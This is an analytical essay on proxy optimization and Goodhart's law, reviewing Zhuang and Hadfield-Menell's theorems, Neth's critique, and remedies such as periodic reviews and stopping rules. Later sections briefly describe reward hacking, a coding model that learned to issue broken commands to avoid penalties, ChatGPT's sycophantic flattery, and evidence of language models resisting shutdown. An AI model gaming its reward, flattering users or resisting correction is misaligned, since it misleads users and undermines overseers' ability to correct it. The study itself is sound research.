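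The loss in this example is limited, so it poorly illustrates Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result, Theorem 2, which gives conditions under which losses can be arbitrarily large. Strictly, the example does not meet those conditions, although they present it as a case that does. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is zero or more, so pushing diversity further below zero would use up budget instead of releasing it. Even if the lower bounds were −100, the robot would leave diversity and well-being at zero, and the total would still be 14.1. The loss to parents at the school with 25 teaching hours is limited for the same reason, since the hours spent on each subject are the square of the level reached.

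### Two attributes and a loss without limit

A different budget, also from Neth, removes this limit. There are again two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Here 2ˣ is the amount of resource that x uses, so raising x by one doubles that amount. Lowering y by one halves the amount y uses. Since that amount never reaches zero, lowering y further always frees more of the resource, and the budget constraint behaves as the model requires at every level, positive or negative.

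The best state gives 10 units of resource to each attribute, so both equal log₂ 10, about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. But the robot drives y down to its lower bound b and gives the remaining resource to x, so x ends at log₂(20 − 2ᵇ).

| Lower bound of y | Final proxy (x) | Final true utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
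| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

x can't exceed log₂ 20 (about 4.32), however low the bound b is. True utility therefore ends below b + 4.32 and falls without limit as b is lowered. When b drops from 0 to −10, the robot gains 0.07 on its proxy and the person loses nearly 10 in true utility.

In terms of resources, y has one of the 20 units at a level of 0 and about a thousandth of a unit at −10. The unlimited loss comes from assuming that the world keeps getting worse without limit as the last traces of something people value are taken away. This is hard to believe of entertainment and easier to believe of food or clean air, although even there death may limit the loss. Neth considers the assumption too strong in general.

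### Theorem 2: when the loss can be arbitrarily large

Theorem 2 uses the compactness condition to identify the worlds that behave like the second example. For any number u, call a state acceptable if it fits the budget and has a true utility of at least u. The condition requires the acceptable states to form a closed and bounded set for every u. It disregards the lower bounds, so attributes may take any value, however negative, that the budget and u permit. Because U and C are continuous, the set is always closed. The condition therefore fails only if, for some u, the set is unbounded, meaning that one could keep changing the world forever in some direction without running out of budget or falling below u.

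In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the set is bounded. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be below u − 4.32. In the example with x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y, the set is unbounded. Lowering x by one and raising y by one keeps the cost the same and raises true utility by one, and this step can be repeated without limit.

To state Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also need a term for harm. They call optimization u-costly if, whatever route the robot takes, true utility ends up no higher than u whenever the proxy approaches its maximum. If the proxy only keeps returning towards its maximum, true utility must keep returning to u or lower.

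**The compactness condition holds if and only if, for every number u, every continuous proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of them, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ is below B.**

The number B comes last in Theorem 2, so it may depend on u. For any level of true utility, however low, one can find a lower bound that lets true utility fall below it. In any one world the lower bounds are fixed, so true utility cannot fall below the level it would have with every attribute at its lower bound. In the example, a lower bound of −10 permits a fall to −5.68. A fall below −100 requires a different world, in which the lower bound of y is below about −104.3.

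Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's summary, that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, is correct only in this sense. Their early supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), names compactness as the key criterion. The published paper also requires the lower bound of an omitted attribute to be low enough. Hadfield-Menell is more careful in the Imbue interview, where he says that optimization drives certain attributes to a minimum, or utility down without limit if there are no bounds.

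The theorem covers "every omitted attribute", so a low enough bound on any one of them is sufficient for its conclusion. Neth's restatement is weaker because it says "some omitted attribute". If the recommendation system had a budget that met the theorem's conditions, a guaranteed minimum of diversity would not protect its users, because the robot could still do unlimited damage through community well-being.

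### Why the theorem holds

When the state converges, Theorem 2 follows from Theorem 1. For any level u, the acceptable states form a bounded set, so attribute k has a lowest value among them. If the lower bound of k is below that value, then by Theorem 1 the robot drives k to its lower bound, which is lower than k is in any acceptable state. The final state is therefore unacceptable, and since it still fits the budget, its true utility must be less than u. In the example, if u = −5, y is never lower than about −9.32 in an acceptable state, so with a lower bound of −10, true utility ends below −5.

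Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own proof also covers a world whose state never settles. Because the set of acceptable states is closed and bounded, one of them has the highest proxy value in the set, M. If the lower bound of k leaves room, lowering k slightly from that state frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, as in the proof of Theorem 1. This gives a feasible state with a proxy above M. As the robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum, the proxy therefore eventually stays above M. No acceptable state has a proxy that high, so true utility is below u from then on.

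The other half of the theorem covers the case where the compactness condition fails at some level u. Then there is an infinite sequence of states that fit the budget and have a true utility of at least u, while some attribute rises or falls without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this sequence to construct a proxy and a route for the robot along which the proxy goes to its maximum but true utility keeps returning to u or higher.

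When compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids the arbitrarily large loss, but the designers may have chosen a different one. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the omitted attribute cannot fall below b. If the proxy is y, true utility ends at 10 − b, so lowering b makes the person better off. If the proxy is x, true utility ends at 5 + b, so lowering b makes the person worse off, and the loss can be as large as in the earlier example.

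One referee summarized Theorem 2 as the claim that going arbitrarily far must do arbitrarily great harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without doing such harm. This summary is blunt but fair, because the compactness condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is also too abstract to compare directly with a company or a school.

### Falling sensitivity

Proposition 1 gives a more intuitive condition that is enough for compactness. It concerns the sensitivity of an attribute, which is the gain in true utility from the attribute per unit of resource spent on it:

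sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The numerator is the value added by a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the amount of budget that increase uses. In the recommendation system, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue starts with a sensitivity of 1/4 and diversity with 1/12, so a small amount of budget adds three times as much value when it is moved from diversity to revenue. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes are at 5. After that, each further shift to revenue takes budget from diversity, where it would add more value.

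By Proposition 1, the compactness condition holds if three things are true.

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- True utility and cost are both additively separable, which means that each is a sum of functions of one attribute.
- A further unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

To see why, suppose the world keeps moving in one direction. Some attributes must fall to free resources for the others, because otherwise the cost would eventually exceed the budget. The sensitivity of the rising attributes tends to zero, while that of the falling attributes stays the same or increases. After some point, moving a unit of resource therefore destroys more value than it creates, by at least a fixed margin. The minimum cost in the third condition ensures that the falling attributes keep releasing resources at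 a steady rate, so the losses add up without limit.

Sensitivity can fall for two reasons. Each further unit of an attribute may use more of the budget than the last, as in the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where it uses twice as much but adds the same utility. Each further unit may also add less utility than the last. Suppose that every unit of x or y uses one unit of a budget of 10, and that true utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so that each further unit adds half as much utility as the one before. If the proxy is x and the lower bound of y is −10, the robot lowers y to −10 and raises x to 20, where more x adds almost no utility, and true utility ends near −1,024.

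This last example meets all three conditions. The example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 does not, because lowering y frees less and less of the budget, but it still satisfies the compactness condition. The conditions in Proposition 1 are therefore sufficient but not necessary. When sensitivity doesn't fall, as with a budget of x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y, moving resources from x to y is always worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell accepts that such a large reallocation may be fine when returns don't diminish.

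Additive separability is the hardest of the three conditions to accept, and the referee who paraphrased Theorem 2 called it "an incredibly strong assumption". In the recommendation system, it means a diverse selection of content is worth just as much in a hostile community as in a friendly one. If the value of one attribute depends on the level of another, the compactness condition may still hold, but Proposition 1 can't establish it, so someone would have to check the set of acceptable states directly.

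## When the theorem applies, and weaker conditions for the same harm

The compactness condition identifies the worlds in which every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. People who run a school or a company usually ask only whether their proxy will leave them worse off than they are now. Neth argues that the condition is a poor guide to that question, because optimization can do good in some worlds that meet it and harm in some that don't. He keeps Theorem 1, under which the robot drives every omitted attribute to its lower bound, and looks for a better reason to think this outcome is bad.

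### One world, two starting points

Neth's first objection uses the two-attribute world with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. This world meets the compactness condition. With both lower bounds at zero, true utility ends at about 4.25 wherever the robot starts. It therefore falls from 6 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 if the starting point is (2, 2).

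The second person gains only because y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −0.3, the same person would lose, ending with a true utility of about 3.96. Theorem 2 requires a low enough bound, but in their introduction Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim harm "starting from any initial state", which is wrong for a person who starts at (2, 2) with lower bounds of zero. Compactness alone is therefore not enough to predict a loss. The outcome also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall and how good the initial state was.

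### Values that have a floor

The second objection is that compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. Suppose true utility never falls below 0, and set the level u in the compactness condition to 0. Every state that fits the budget is then acceptable. Lowering an attribute always reduces the cost, so one can lower it forever without exceeding the budget. The set of acceptable states is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails.

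Neth illustrates this by changing true utility in the same world from x + y to the sigmoid function

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾),

which squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state is still at about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 0.9987. The robot still goes to (4.25, 0), which has a value of 0.9859, and a person who started at (3, 3) with 0.9975 still loses. Compactness fails, yet the robot behaves exactly as before and the person ranks the outcomes exactly as before.

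Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could reply that their theorem is right to exclude this case because it concerns unlimited losses, which a function that stays above 0 can't produce. This reply defends the theorem, but it also shows that compactness is a condition for unlimited loss, whereas most accounts of proxy failure, including the gradual ones, require only a serious loss. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause separate problems in decisions under uncertainty, so a theory of proxies should not depend on them.

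### Minimal Balance

Neth's first replacement concerns the best state that resources allow.

**Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.**

Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the robot never ends in a best state, because it ends with all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds. Four small worlds, all with lower bounds of zero, show how the condition differs from compactness.

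| Budget | True utility | Proxy | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Robot reaches the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 | x + y | x | holds | holds | no |
| 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 | σ(x + y) | x | fails | holds | no |
| x + y ≤ 5 | x + 2y | y | fails | fails | yes |
| 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 | x + 2y | y | holds | fails | yes |

The third row is the linear world from the previous section, where the person would also have given every resource to y. In the fourth row, which Neth uses to show that compactness doesn't imply Minimal Balance, keeping x at zero already uses 8 of the 20 units, and raising it would lose more value in y than it adds. The best state is therefore (0, 3.58), which a robot that maximizes y also reaches.

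Minimal Balance gives the right answer in all four rows, and must whenever the proxy contains a single attribute. If the condition does not hold, some best state has every omitted attribute at its lower bound, and the only remaining use for the resources is to raise the one measured attribute as far as possible. With several attributes in the proxy, the robot could still miss the best state by dividing resources badly among them.

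The linear world is safe partly because its returns never diminish. *When Goodharting is optimal*, an essay on the same puzzle, describes a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares but isn't sure which. If every turn is worth the same, its best policy is to pick the more likely square and stay there. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, its best policy is to keep returning to both. The essay concludes that people fear one-sided optimization because they know their values have diminishing returns. For example, doubling the amount of friendship in the universe would not make up for losing all the fun.

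Constant returns alone don't ensure safety, however. The designers of the linear world must also happen to measure y, the more valuable attribute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce performance on the real target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy is like an agreement that some of them would reach without the others, and a good agreement for everyone would be unlikely to leave all the absent parties with nothing. The comparison makes the condition plausible for values such as health, friendship and freedom, but it is less convincing for a long list of minor attributes, some of which people might happily give up altogether.

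### Actual Balance

Missing the best state is a mild harm. The person who starts at (2, 2) never reaches the highest available true utility, 6.64, but is still better off with the robot than without it. Neth proposes a stronger condition to predict when the robot leaves the person worse off than the status quo.

**Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.**

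The robot ends with that attribute at its lower bound, so the final state is worse than the starting one. At (3, 3) the condition holds, because the best feasible state with y at zero is worth 4.25 and the person starts with 6. At (2, 2) it fails, because the person starts with only 4. The school with 25 teaching hours also meets the condition, because it began with a true utility of 6 and can't exceed 5 without any time for curiosity.

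Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have all its omitted attributes at their lower bounds. Actual Balance does not imply that things get better before they get worse, since a person who starts at the best state is worse off from the first step.

The three conditions also differ in how precisely people must measure value. Changing the unit or zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect whether compactness holds. A transformation such as the sigmoid can, because it changes the distances between states while keeping their order. Someone who can only rank states therefore can't say whether compactness holds. Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which can be incomplete. Minimal Balance requires even less, because it is unaffected by any change that leaves the best states the same.

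Neth counts this in favour of his conditions, and he is right about measurement, but a condition with weak measurement assumptions can still take a lot of knowledge to check. To check Minimal Balance, one has to know what the best feasible world looks like, which nobody has observed. Actual Balance is easier to check because one side of the comparison is the world as it is.

### How much the person loses

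Neth defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility the robot ends with. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility the robot ends with.

| Start | True utility at the start | True utility at the end | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
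| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |

Ideal loss is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on the start. Minimal Balance guarantees that ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees the same for actual loss. Unlike the conditions, the sizes of these losses depend on the scale. Under the sigmoid function, the ideal loss is only about 0.013.

Neth uses ideal loss to decide when a better measure is worth obtaining. If measuring and maximizing true utility reduced utility by 2 units, the result would be 6.64 − 2 = 4.64, which beats the 4.25 that the proxy delivers. If it reduced utility by 3, the proxy would be the better choice. A person at (3, 3) can also leave things alone and keep 6. For that person, maximizing the proxy is never the best choice, and measuring true utility is worthwhile only if it reduces utility by less than 0.64.

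### How much Actual Balance assumes

In the two-attribute world, Actual Balance assumes the loss it is used to prove. The robot ends in the best feasible state with y at its lower bound, so Actual Balance holds if and only if the robot leaves the person worse off than at the start. The condition therefore gives no independent reason to expect a loss.

With more attributes, the robot can reduce true utility even when Actual Balance fails. The recommendation system with four attributes began with a true utility of 16, and the robot reduced it to 14.1 by driving diversity and community well-being to zero. Actual Balance fails here because the system could reach 17.3, more than it started with, with diversity at zero and the budget spread evenly over the other three attributes. The same is true with well-being at zero. Neth's condition covers the loss of one omitted attribute at a time, but the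 robot minimizes all of them. A weaker condition would be enough for his argument: the starting state must be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds. The recommendation system meets this condition, since it can reach at most 14.1 with diversity and well-being both at zero.

Actual Balance is still somewhat useful because it does not mention a robot, and it mentions the proxy only to identify which attributes the proxy omits. People can ask whether any amount of revenue would compensate for the complete loss of community life without knowing anything about machine learning. If they answer no, and if Theorem 1 applies, the harm follows. To reject that conclusion, a critic has to say whether the premise about values or the premise about machines is false.

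Neth gives little support for the first premise. He suggests that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. He mentions Chesterton's fence, the maxim that nobody should remove a fence before learning why someone built it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that today's world is better than every feasible world without some omitted attribute, a claim that would be false for a person at (2, 2).

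New technology makes the premise harder to satisfy, because the comparison covers every state that resources allow. Suppose AI raised the budget in the two-attribute world from 20 to 65. The robot would then end at (6, 0), and the person who started at (3, 3) would still have 6. Ideal loss would have grown from 2.40 to about 4.04, so the person would be no worse off than at the start but much further from the best result the resources allowed. With any larger budget, that person would gain from the robot even though it destroys y completely. Christiano and Clarke both expect AI to make people richer, at least for a time. On their assumptions, the claim that people end up worse off than today needs more support than the claim that they miss most of what AI could have given them.

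### No rate and no date

All these results concern the state the robot eventually approaches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the robot's movement with a rate function, which gives the direction and speed of change at each moment, but leave the function almost entirely unspecified.

The theorems don't determine when the harm comes, as a calculation from the start at (3, 3) shows. Suppose the robot first puts the idle resources into x, which raises true utility from 6 to about 6.58. It then lowers y by 1% at every step and gives the freed resources to x. True utility falls from the first of these steps but takes about 40 of them to get back to 6, at (4, 2). The person becomes worse off than at the start after a little more than three years if a step takes a month, and after about 400 years if it takes a decade. A robot with either step length satisfies every assumption of the theorems.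 So does a robot that first wrecks both attributes and then rebuilds only x. In that case the person is worst off early and has partly recovered by the end.

The theorems don't give a rate of decline, which is a serious gap for a claim about gradual failure. Christiano's story depends on a decline slow enough for people to go along with it but too fast for them to repair the damage. The theorems are equally consistent with a collapse within a week and an erosion over a thousand years, so they aren't evidence for gradual failure over sudden failure. They are also hard to test against history. Twenty years in which both the proxy and true utility rise would not contradict them, because the fall may come later. Barnett and colleagues complained about this kind of theory. Over a very long decline, it also becomes hard to believe that the proxy, budget and values stay fixed, as the theorems assume.

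Neth cites Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to hope that we die before the proxy fails. That is a fair defence of studying the long run, but it gives no reason to expect the failure within a lifetime.

Some other models do include rates, but they measure the decline against optimization pressure instead of time. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and optimization as selecting only cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal's expected value keeps growing in proportion to m. The paper also includes a case in which very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, the goal's expected value shrinks towards zero in proportion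 to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where a larger b means that extreme errors are rarer. With b = 3, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter. Rarer extreme errors make the decline faster in this example, so its speed also depends on exactly how the errors are related to the goal.

Measured rates exist for language models. Developers often train such a model to please a reward model, which is a second model that has learned from comparisons which answers people prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let a large model stand in for the human judges and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The improvement in true quality grew roughly as

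√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization has moved the model's answers away from those it gave originally. Pressure beyond about log M gains nothing more and risks a decline. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%.

The formula fits the data closely, with an R² of 97 to 99%, and a developer can use it to calculate how much optimization pressure a given amount of data can support. Predicting when the harm would occur would also require knowing how quickly developers increase K, how quickly they collect better data, and whether they stop when the answers get worse.

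## Correcting the proxy while it is being optimized

The results so far assume that people choose a proxy once and then leave the robot alone, but in practice people watch what happens and change the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies: restricting what the robot may change, and letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that true utility is concave and cost is convex. Roughly, this means each additional unit of an attribute adds no more value than the one before it and uses at least as much of the budget.

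### Leaving the omitted attributes alone

Proposition 2 concerns a robot that can't change the omitted attributes. The designers set its proxy equal to true utility with every omitted attribute fixed at its current level. Those attributes stay at that level in every state the robot can reach, so the proxy equals true utility in all of those states. Every gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain for the person, however hard the robot optimizes.

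In the recommendation system, a robot that must keep diversity and well-being at their starting levels can only use the idle budget. It stops when that budget runs out, with a true utility of 19.5 out of a possible 20, whereas the unrestricted robot continued until true utility fell to 14.1.

It is hard for the robot to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them for it. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by limiting how much an AI system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

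### Reviews and the efficient robot

In the second remedy, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Proposition 3 shows that reviews alone guarantee nothing. The model allows a robot to raise a measured attribute by 0.01 while lowering an omitted one by 100, because the proxy still rises. If people plan for the worst robot that fits the assumptions, their best policy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. A speed limit wouldn't help, since a slow robot can also lower omitted attributes far more than it raises measured ones.

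Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it never moves to a state if it could get at least as high a proxy value by changing some attribute less and no attribute more. Such a robot may still reduce diversity, but only to free up resources for more revenue or engagement.

Under Theorem 3, people should then include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those for which a unit of resource currently adds the most true utility, and treat the others as fixed. Close enough to the starting state, any state with a higher proxy that the efficient robot can reach also has a higher true utility, because the robot moves resources only from attributes where they add less value to attributes where they add more. The resulting gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from changing sensitivities grows with the square of the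 distance, so the gain is larger over short distances.

### How often people have to look

Suppose a world has the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and a true utility of x + y, and starts at (4, 0) with a true utility of 4. Here x uses 16 units of resource, y uses one, and three are idle. The sensitivity of y is 16 times that of x, so people make y the proxy. An efficient robot first gives the idle units to y, which moves the world to (4, 2) and raises true utility to 6. It then moves resources from x to y, which increases true utility until x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. If the next review comes only when y reaches 4.2, x will have fallen to 0.70 and true utility to about 4.9.

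By Proposition 4, people are better off at each review than at the one before if the proxy has risen and the robot's maximum speed, multiplied by the time between reviews, does not exceed the radius of the region in which Theorem 3 holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell interpret the speed condition to mean that the robot must not change the world too quickly compared with the time people need to react.

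The last column of the table shows how far the robot can move from each state, with y as the proxy, before true utility drops below its level at that state. The lower bounds are zero.

| x | y | True utility | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | no limit |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 0.83 |
| 3.46 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 0.41 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |

If the robot moves at most one unit a month, people need to review it only every 2.8 months at (4, 2), but about every 12 days at (3.46, 3.17). The safe interval shrinks to zero as the world approaches its best state, though by then there is little left to gain and people can switch the robot off. The guarantee also covers only the change since the previous review. Someone who reviews at (4, 0) and next at y = 4.2 has gained, from 4 to 4.9, despite missing the best state on the way, but someone who also reviewed at (4, 2)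 has lost 1.1 since that review.

In this model, reviewing the proxy late causes no permanent loss. At (0.70, 4.2), people can make x the proxy, and the robot will move resources back. Real losses, such as an extinct species or a forgotten skill, may not be reversible. Christiano and Clarke worry most about changes that people can no longer undo, which the model leaves out.

### Reaching the best state

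Proposition 5 combines the remedies. At each review, people put only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others constant. The world then converges to a state with the highest feasible true utility. In the recommendation system, this takes four rounds if each round runs until the proxy stops rising.

| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
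|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| 2 | quality, well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | revenue, quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The speed condition no longer matters, because the proxy and true utility rise together in every round. A late review wastes time but does no harm. However, the designers must meet the requirements of both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that each remedy is hard to achieve even alone.

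### What people would have to know

Neth replies that the remedy requires the measurements that proxies were meant to avoid. To choose the right attributes at every review, people have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, which depends on true utility. This is a strong objection to Proposition 5, but a weaker one to Theorem 3, which only requires people to know which attributes currently matter most per unit of resource. For example, a parent may notice that a child is short of free time without being able to measure the shortage.

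People may also be able to correct a proxy just by comparing outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on a faulty proxy in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A judge then compares the system's behaviour with that of a reference system, and the method learns a correction to the proxy from the judge's choices. In one of their four test environments, the system sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic. The proxy omits the political harm lockdowns cause, so the system keeps strict rules even when few people are infected.

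After repair, the systems outperformed the reference system in all four environments. In a simulation of insulin treatment, however, optimizing the repaired proxy for longer eventually made the results worse again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the system's behaviour stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference system's, provided the judge makes no errors and some other conditions hold. But the judge in the experiments was a program that used the true objective, so its choices always reflected the political cost. Human judges may overlook an attribute for the same reason the designers left it out.

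### Stopping when things get worse

Neth prefers a less ambitious rule, which he calls chill optimization. People optimize the best proxy they can find, stop when things start getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. If the robot starts at (4, 0), the rule would stop it near the best state. The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step, but it limits the loss to what happens before people notice and act.

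It can be hard to tell when optimization is causing harm. Neth points out that its effects may be delayed, and that a natural disaster or a hostile actor may make things worse while the optimization is helping. Economic growth can also hide the harm. Suppose technology raises the budget from 20 to 200 while the robot moves everything from x to y. True utility can then rise steadily from 6.64 to 7.64, so the stopping rule is never triggered, even though the best feasible state by then has a utility of 13.29.

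Even if every approved change raises the measured score, the true score can fall. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers programs that repeatedly replace themselves with versions that solve more tasks within a time limit. It proves that every replacement can lower the true score, which is the number of tasks solved without the limit. For example, suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to meet the limit, and each update speeds up one task enough to meet it while breaking another slow one. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The paper recommends occasionally testing with a longer time limit.

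In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a rule for when to stop training systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The rule doesn't depend on noticing a decline in the true reward, but it requires an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, expressed as an angle θ. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the highest possible gain, which is half the highest possible gain when θ is 30 degrees.

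In their simulations, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never with it. But the rule also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment, because it stopped some runs that would have kept improving. If people set the angle too low, the rule may not prevent any of the harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit optimization power.

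Regular checks can take fewer resources when an independent measure of quality exists. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform that trains many language models and stops a run after two successive falls in a separate quality score. With a check after every 15% of training, the rule caught 99% of the runs that were going wrong and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Checking every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, but checking every 30% saved less than 1%, because there was hardly time for two falls before training ended. Rare checks saved this little even though the simulation makes detection fairly easy, since the bad runs decline clearly and the quality score has little noise.

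### How fast people can correct a target, and whether they still can

Whether reviews can prevent gradual failure therefore depends partly on how fast AI systems change the world compared with how fast people revise their targets. A software company can revise a target within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor updates its coding model from users' reactions as often as every five hours. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded cases with broken commands. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the reward to correct both habits. Users currently respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect less frequent feedback as models take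 on longer tasks.

Corrections can take longer when the usual measures look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. One of the update's new training signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, automated tests and user trials were positive, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company relied on the positive results and began the release on 24 April. By 27 April it could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

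OpenAI could do this because it controlled the product and still had the old version. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that having an undamaged starting point also mattered. In each of four rounds, a larger model standing in for people judged a language model's latest answers. They then retrained the reward model with these judgments and optimized the language model again. The gap between proxy and true quality shrank but never closed, and progress slowed after the third round. Restarting from the original language model each time worked best. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, the average true score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds, even though the reward model had new data.

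A society can't restore an earlier version of itself, and often nobody has the authority to change its targets. Journals and universities had decades to act on warnings about low statistical power, far longer than OpenAI had, but no single institution could correct the problem for all of them.

People must also remain able to correct the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy fails if the robot can prevent people from adjusting it. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to construct goals that give an AI agent no reason to resist. Under such a goal, the agent's best actions don't depend on whether an update sent through an approved channel would actually change the goal.

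Such goals would not remove the human obstacles that Clarke describes, such as lobbying and competition. To find out whether institutions are becoming less able to correct bad targets, researchers could measure how long corrections take after the first signs of harm, and whether the delay grows as institutions hand more of their work to AI.

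## Proxies that include every value but weigh them wrongly

Most of the corrections so far try to add a missing attribute to the proxy or protect that attribute from the robot. If the proxy rises with everything people value, it omits nothing, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. But the proxy can still weigh the attributes wrongly, as the target based on GCSE grades did.

### Tests that a bad proxy can pass

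Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who train a powerful agent, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it optimize the world. The agent's value function g is the proxy, and f is true utility. They ask whether a disastrous g can pass the check.

In this model, an optimizer is a rule that takes the function g being maximized, a starting probability for every state of the world and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns new probabilities. When k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

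A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, expected true utility ends at η or lower as k grows without limit. If it ends at the lowest value f can take, the proxy is called catastrophic. The definition is strict because a proxy that does harm under some optimizers and good under others doesn't count.

The first result concerns a world with finitely many states, each rated between 0 and 1. The researchers' check guarantees that g differs from f in at most a fraction β of the states. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

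| Switches | True utility | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. If all four start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer raises the probability of a crash from 25% to 70% at k = 10 and to 99% at k = 50.

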